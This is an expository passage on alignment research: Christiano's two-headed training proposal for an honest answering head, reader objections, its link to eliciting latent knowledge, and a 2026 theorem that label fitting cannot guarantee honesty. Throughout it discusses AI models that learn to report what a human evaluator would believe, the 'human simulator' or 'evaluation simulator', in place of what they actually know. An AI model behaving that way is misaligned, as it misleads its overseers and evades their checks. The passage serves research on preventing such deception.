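Scherlis also described a use unrelated to honesty. The procedure draws two solutions to a problem at once and requires them to agree on a set of tests. Two copies of the simplest solution get no boost because they always agree, while two different solutions get a large one because they agree only under special circumstances. The procedure therefore tends to find the two simplest solutions that really differ, although it does not identify which is which. He suggested trying it on image recognition, to find the second-simplest way to recognise a dog.

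The most persistent objection from readers was that the two heads would become identical. Two predicting heads take about N + 1,000 bits to specify, because the second needs few extra bits once the first exists, and their agreement saves none. An honest head and a predictor also take N + 1,000 bits. Identical heads therefore need no fewer bits than this pair, but the first step doesn't rule them out.

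One reader argued that Christiano's objective is highest when θ₁ and θ₂ are equal. Christiano replied that the midpoint between θ₀ and θ₂ would be at least as good. He said the integral term also rewards a first stage that pushes the heads apart in a way that improving the model reverses. He added that the first step only evens out the costs, and that even this is plausible only with a stop-gradient on one head.

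In a second exchange, about Hubinger's version, a reader pointed out that drawing two heads until they compute the same function has the same effect as drawing one and copying it, except that each function's probability is squared. This would double the existing preference for simple heads, which is the opposite of what the design needs. Hubinger answered that the heads are different functions of the world model's conclusions and give the same answers only when the right human model is in place. The first stage can fix two different heads and leave a gap that only a competent human model can fill. The reader accepted the mechanism but still saw no reason to expect that the complexity saved would offset the honest head's added complexity.

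Experiments have measured what a stop-gradient does in self-supervised networks that avoid collapse, but no comparable experiment has measured its effect in the two-headed design.

### What happened to the proposal

Christiano promised a longer post about the nested optimisation and, if the ideas proved important, a simpler algorithm with working code. Scherlis was still expecting the post in January 2022. Neither the post nor any experiment with the two-headed network seems to have appeared. In the discussion of Hubinger's analysis, Christiano wrote that other, larger problems were very likely to make the whole family of approaches fail, and that understanding those problems should come first.

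A small experiment would still be informative, because its designers could build a setting where they know the truth. A simulated labeller could answer questions about a simple world correctly on the trusted data and make known mistakes elsewhere. The main measurement would be the honest head's accuracy on questions the labeller gets wrong. Running the design with the full gradient, with Christiano's stop-gradient and without any agreement term would show whether agreement helps and whether blocking the gradient matters. Changing the relative learning rates of θ₁ and θ₂ would test the assumption behind the shortcut. Comparing the world model before and after a step on C alone would reveal leakage.

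Christiano and others moved on to the broader problem of how to train an AI to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer, which they named eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). They kept the contrast between the two models but renamed them the direct translator, which reports what the world model contains, and the human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude. The ELK report also includes a strategy similar to the two-headed algorithm. This strategy penalises a reporter (the part that answers questions) if it works with many different world models.

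Other strategies use different signals to separate the direct translator from the human simulator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two situations that look identical to a human observer, but a diamond is still on its pedestal in the first and gone in the second. Asked whether the diamond is still there, the human simulator answers yes both times, while the direct translator answers yes in the first and no in the second. Because the direct translator's answers vary more, one proposed regulariser rewards reporters whose answers are harder to predict. Like the agreement condition, this regulariser is meant to favour honesty using a property other than fit to the labels.

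### The 2026 impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved that fitting the labels cannot be enough to guarantee honest answers. They represent the agent's environment as a diagram of variables that cause one another. Some variables are latent, meaning that the developers cannot observe them, so the training reward cannot depend on them directly. An honest answer gives the value that the agent considers most probable, while an evaluation simulator gives the answer that the evaluator believes to be true. The theorems concern robustly capable agents, whose behaviour is optimal under every change in the environment within a given range.

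Their first theorem is that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn the pattern of those mistakes, every robustly capable agent is the evaluation simulator and none is honest. This is the formal counterpart of Christiano's warning that labelling errors eventually lead training to select the predictor, whatever the prior.

The second theorem assumes perfect evaluations during training. If the evaluator would still make mistakes in some situation outside the training distributions, and the training method is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on those distributions, the method may output the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. This can happen because both goals lead to exactly the same behaviour throughout training. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model trained to judge whether code is correct. If an engineer labels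 every training snippet correctly, predicting the truth and predicting the engineer's labels earn the same reward. The two predictions differ on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to find.

Several assumptions make honesty easier to define than it would be in practice. The developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables, every question is only about the value of a variable, and the agent is never wrong about what it observes. The evaluator has a correct model of the world and makes mistakes only because some variables are hidden. Friedl and colleagues list the shared variables and the restricted questions among their limitations.

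The most important assumption for the two-headed design is indifference. The theorem establishes that an indifferent method may produce a simulator, but not how likely that is, and it does not cover a method that favours some capable agents over others for reasons besides their behaviour in training. Christiano's prior is an attempt to create such a preference. His first step aims only for a tie between the honest model and the predictor, so training could still produce either, much as the theorem describes. The second step has to create the preference, by adding cases where the designers must catch mistakes that ordinary labellers make. A model that predicts the designers' best efforts also gets those cases right, so the honest head's advantage over it depends on the assumed difference between 1,000 and 2,000 bits.
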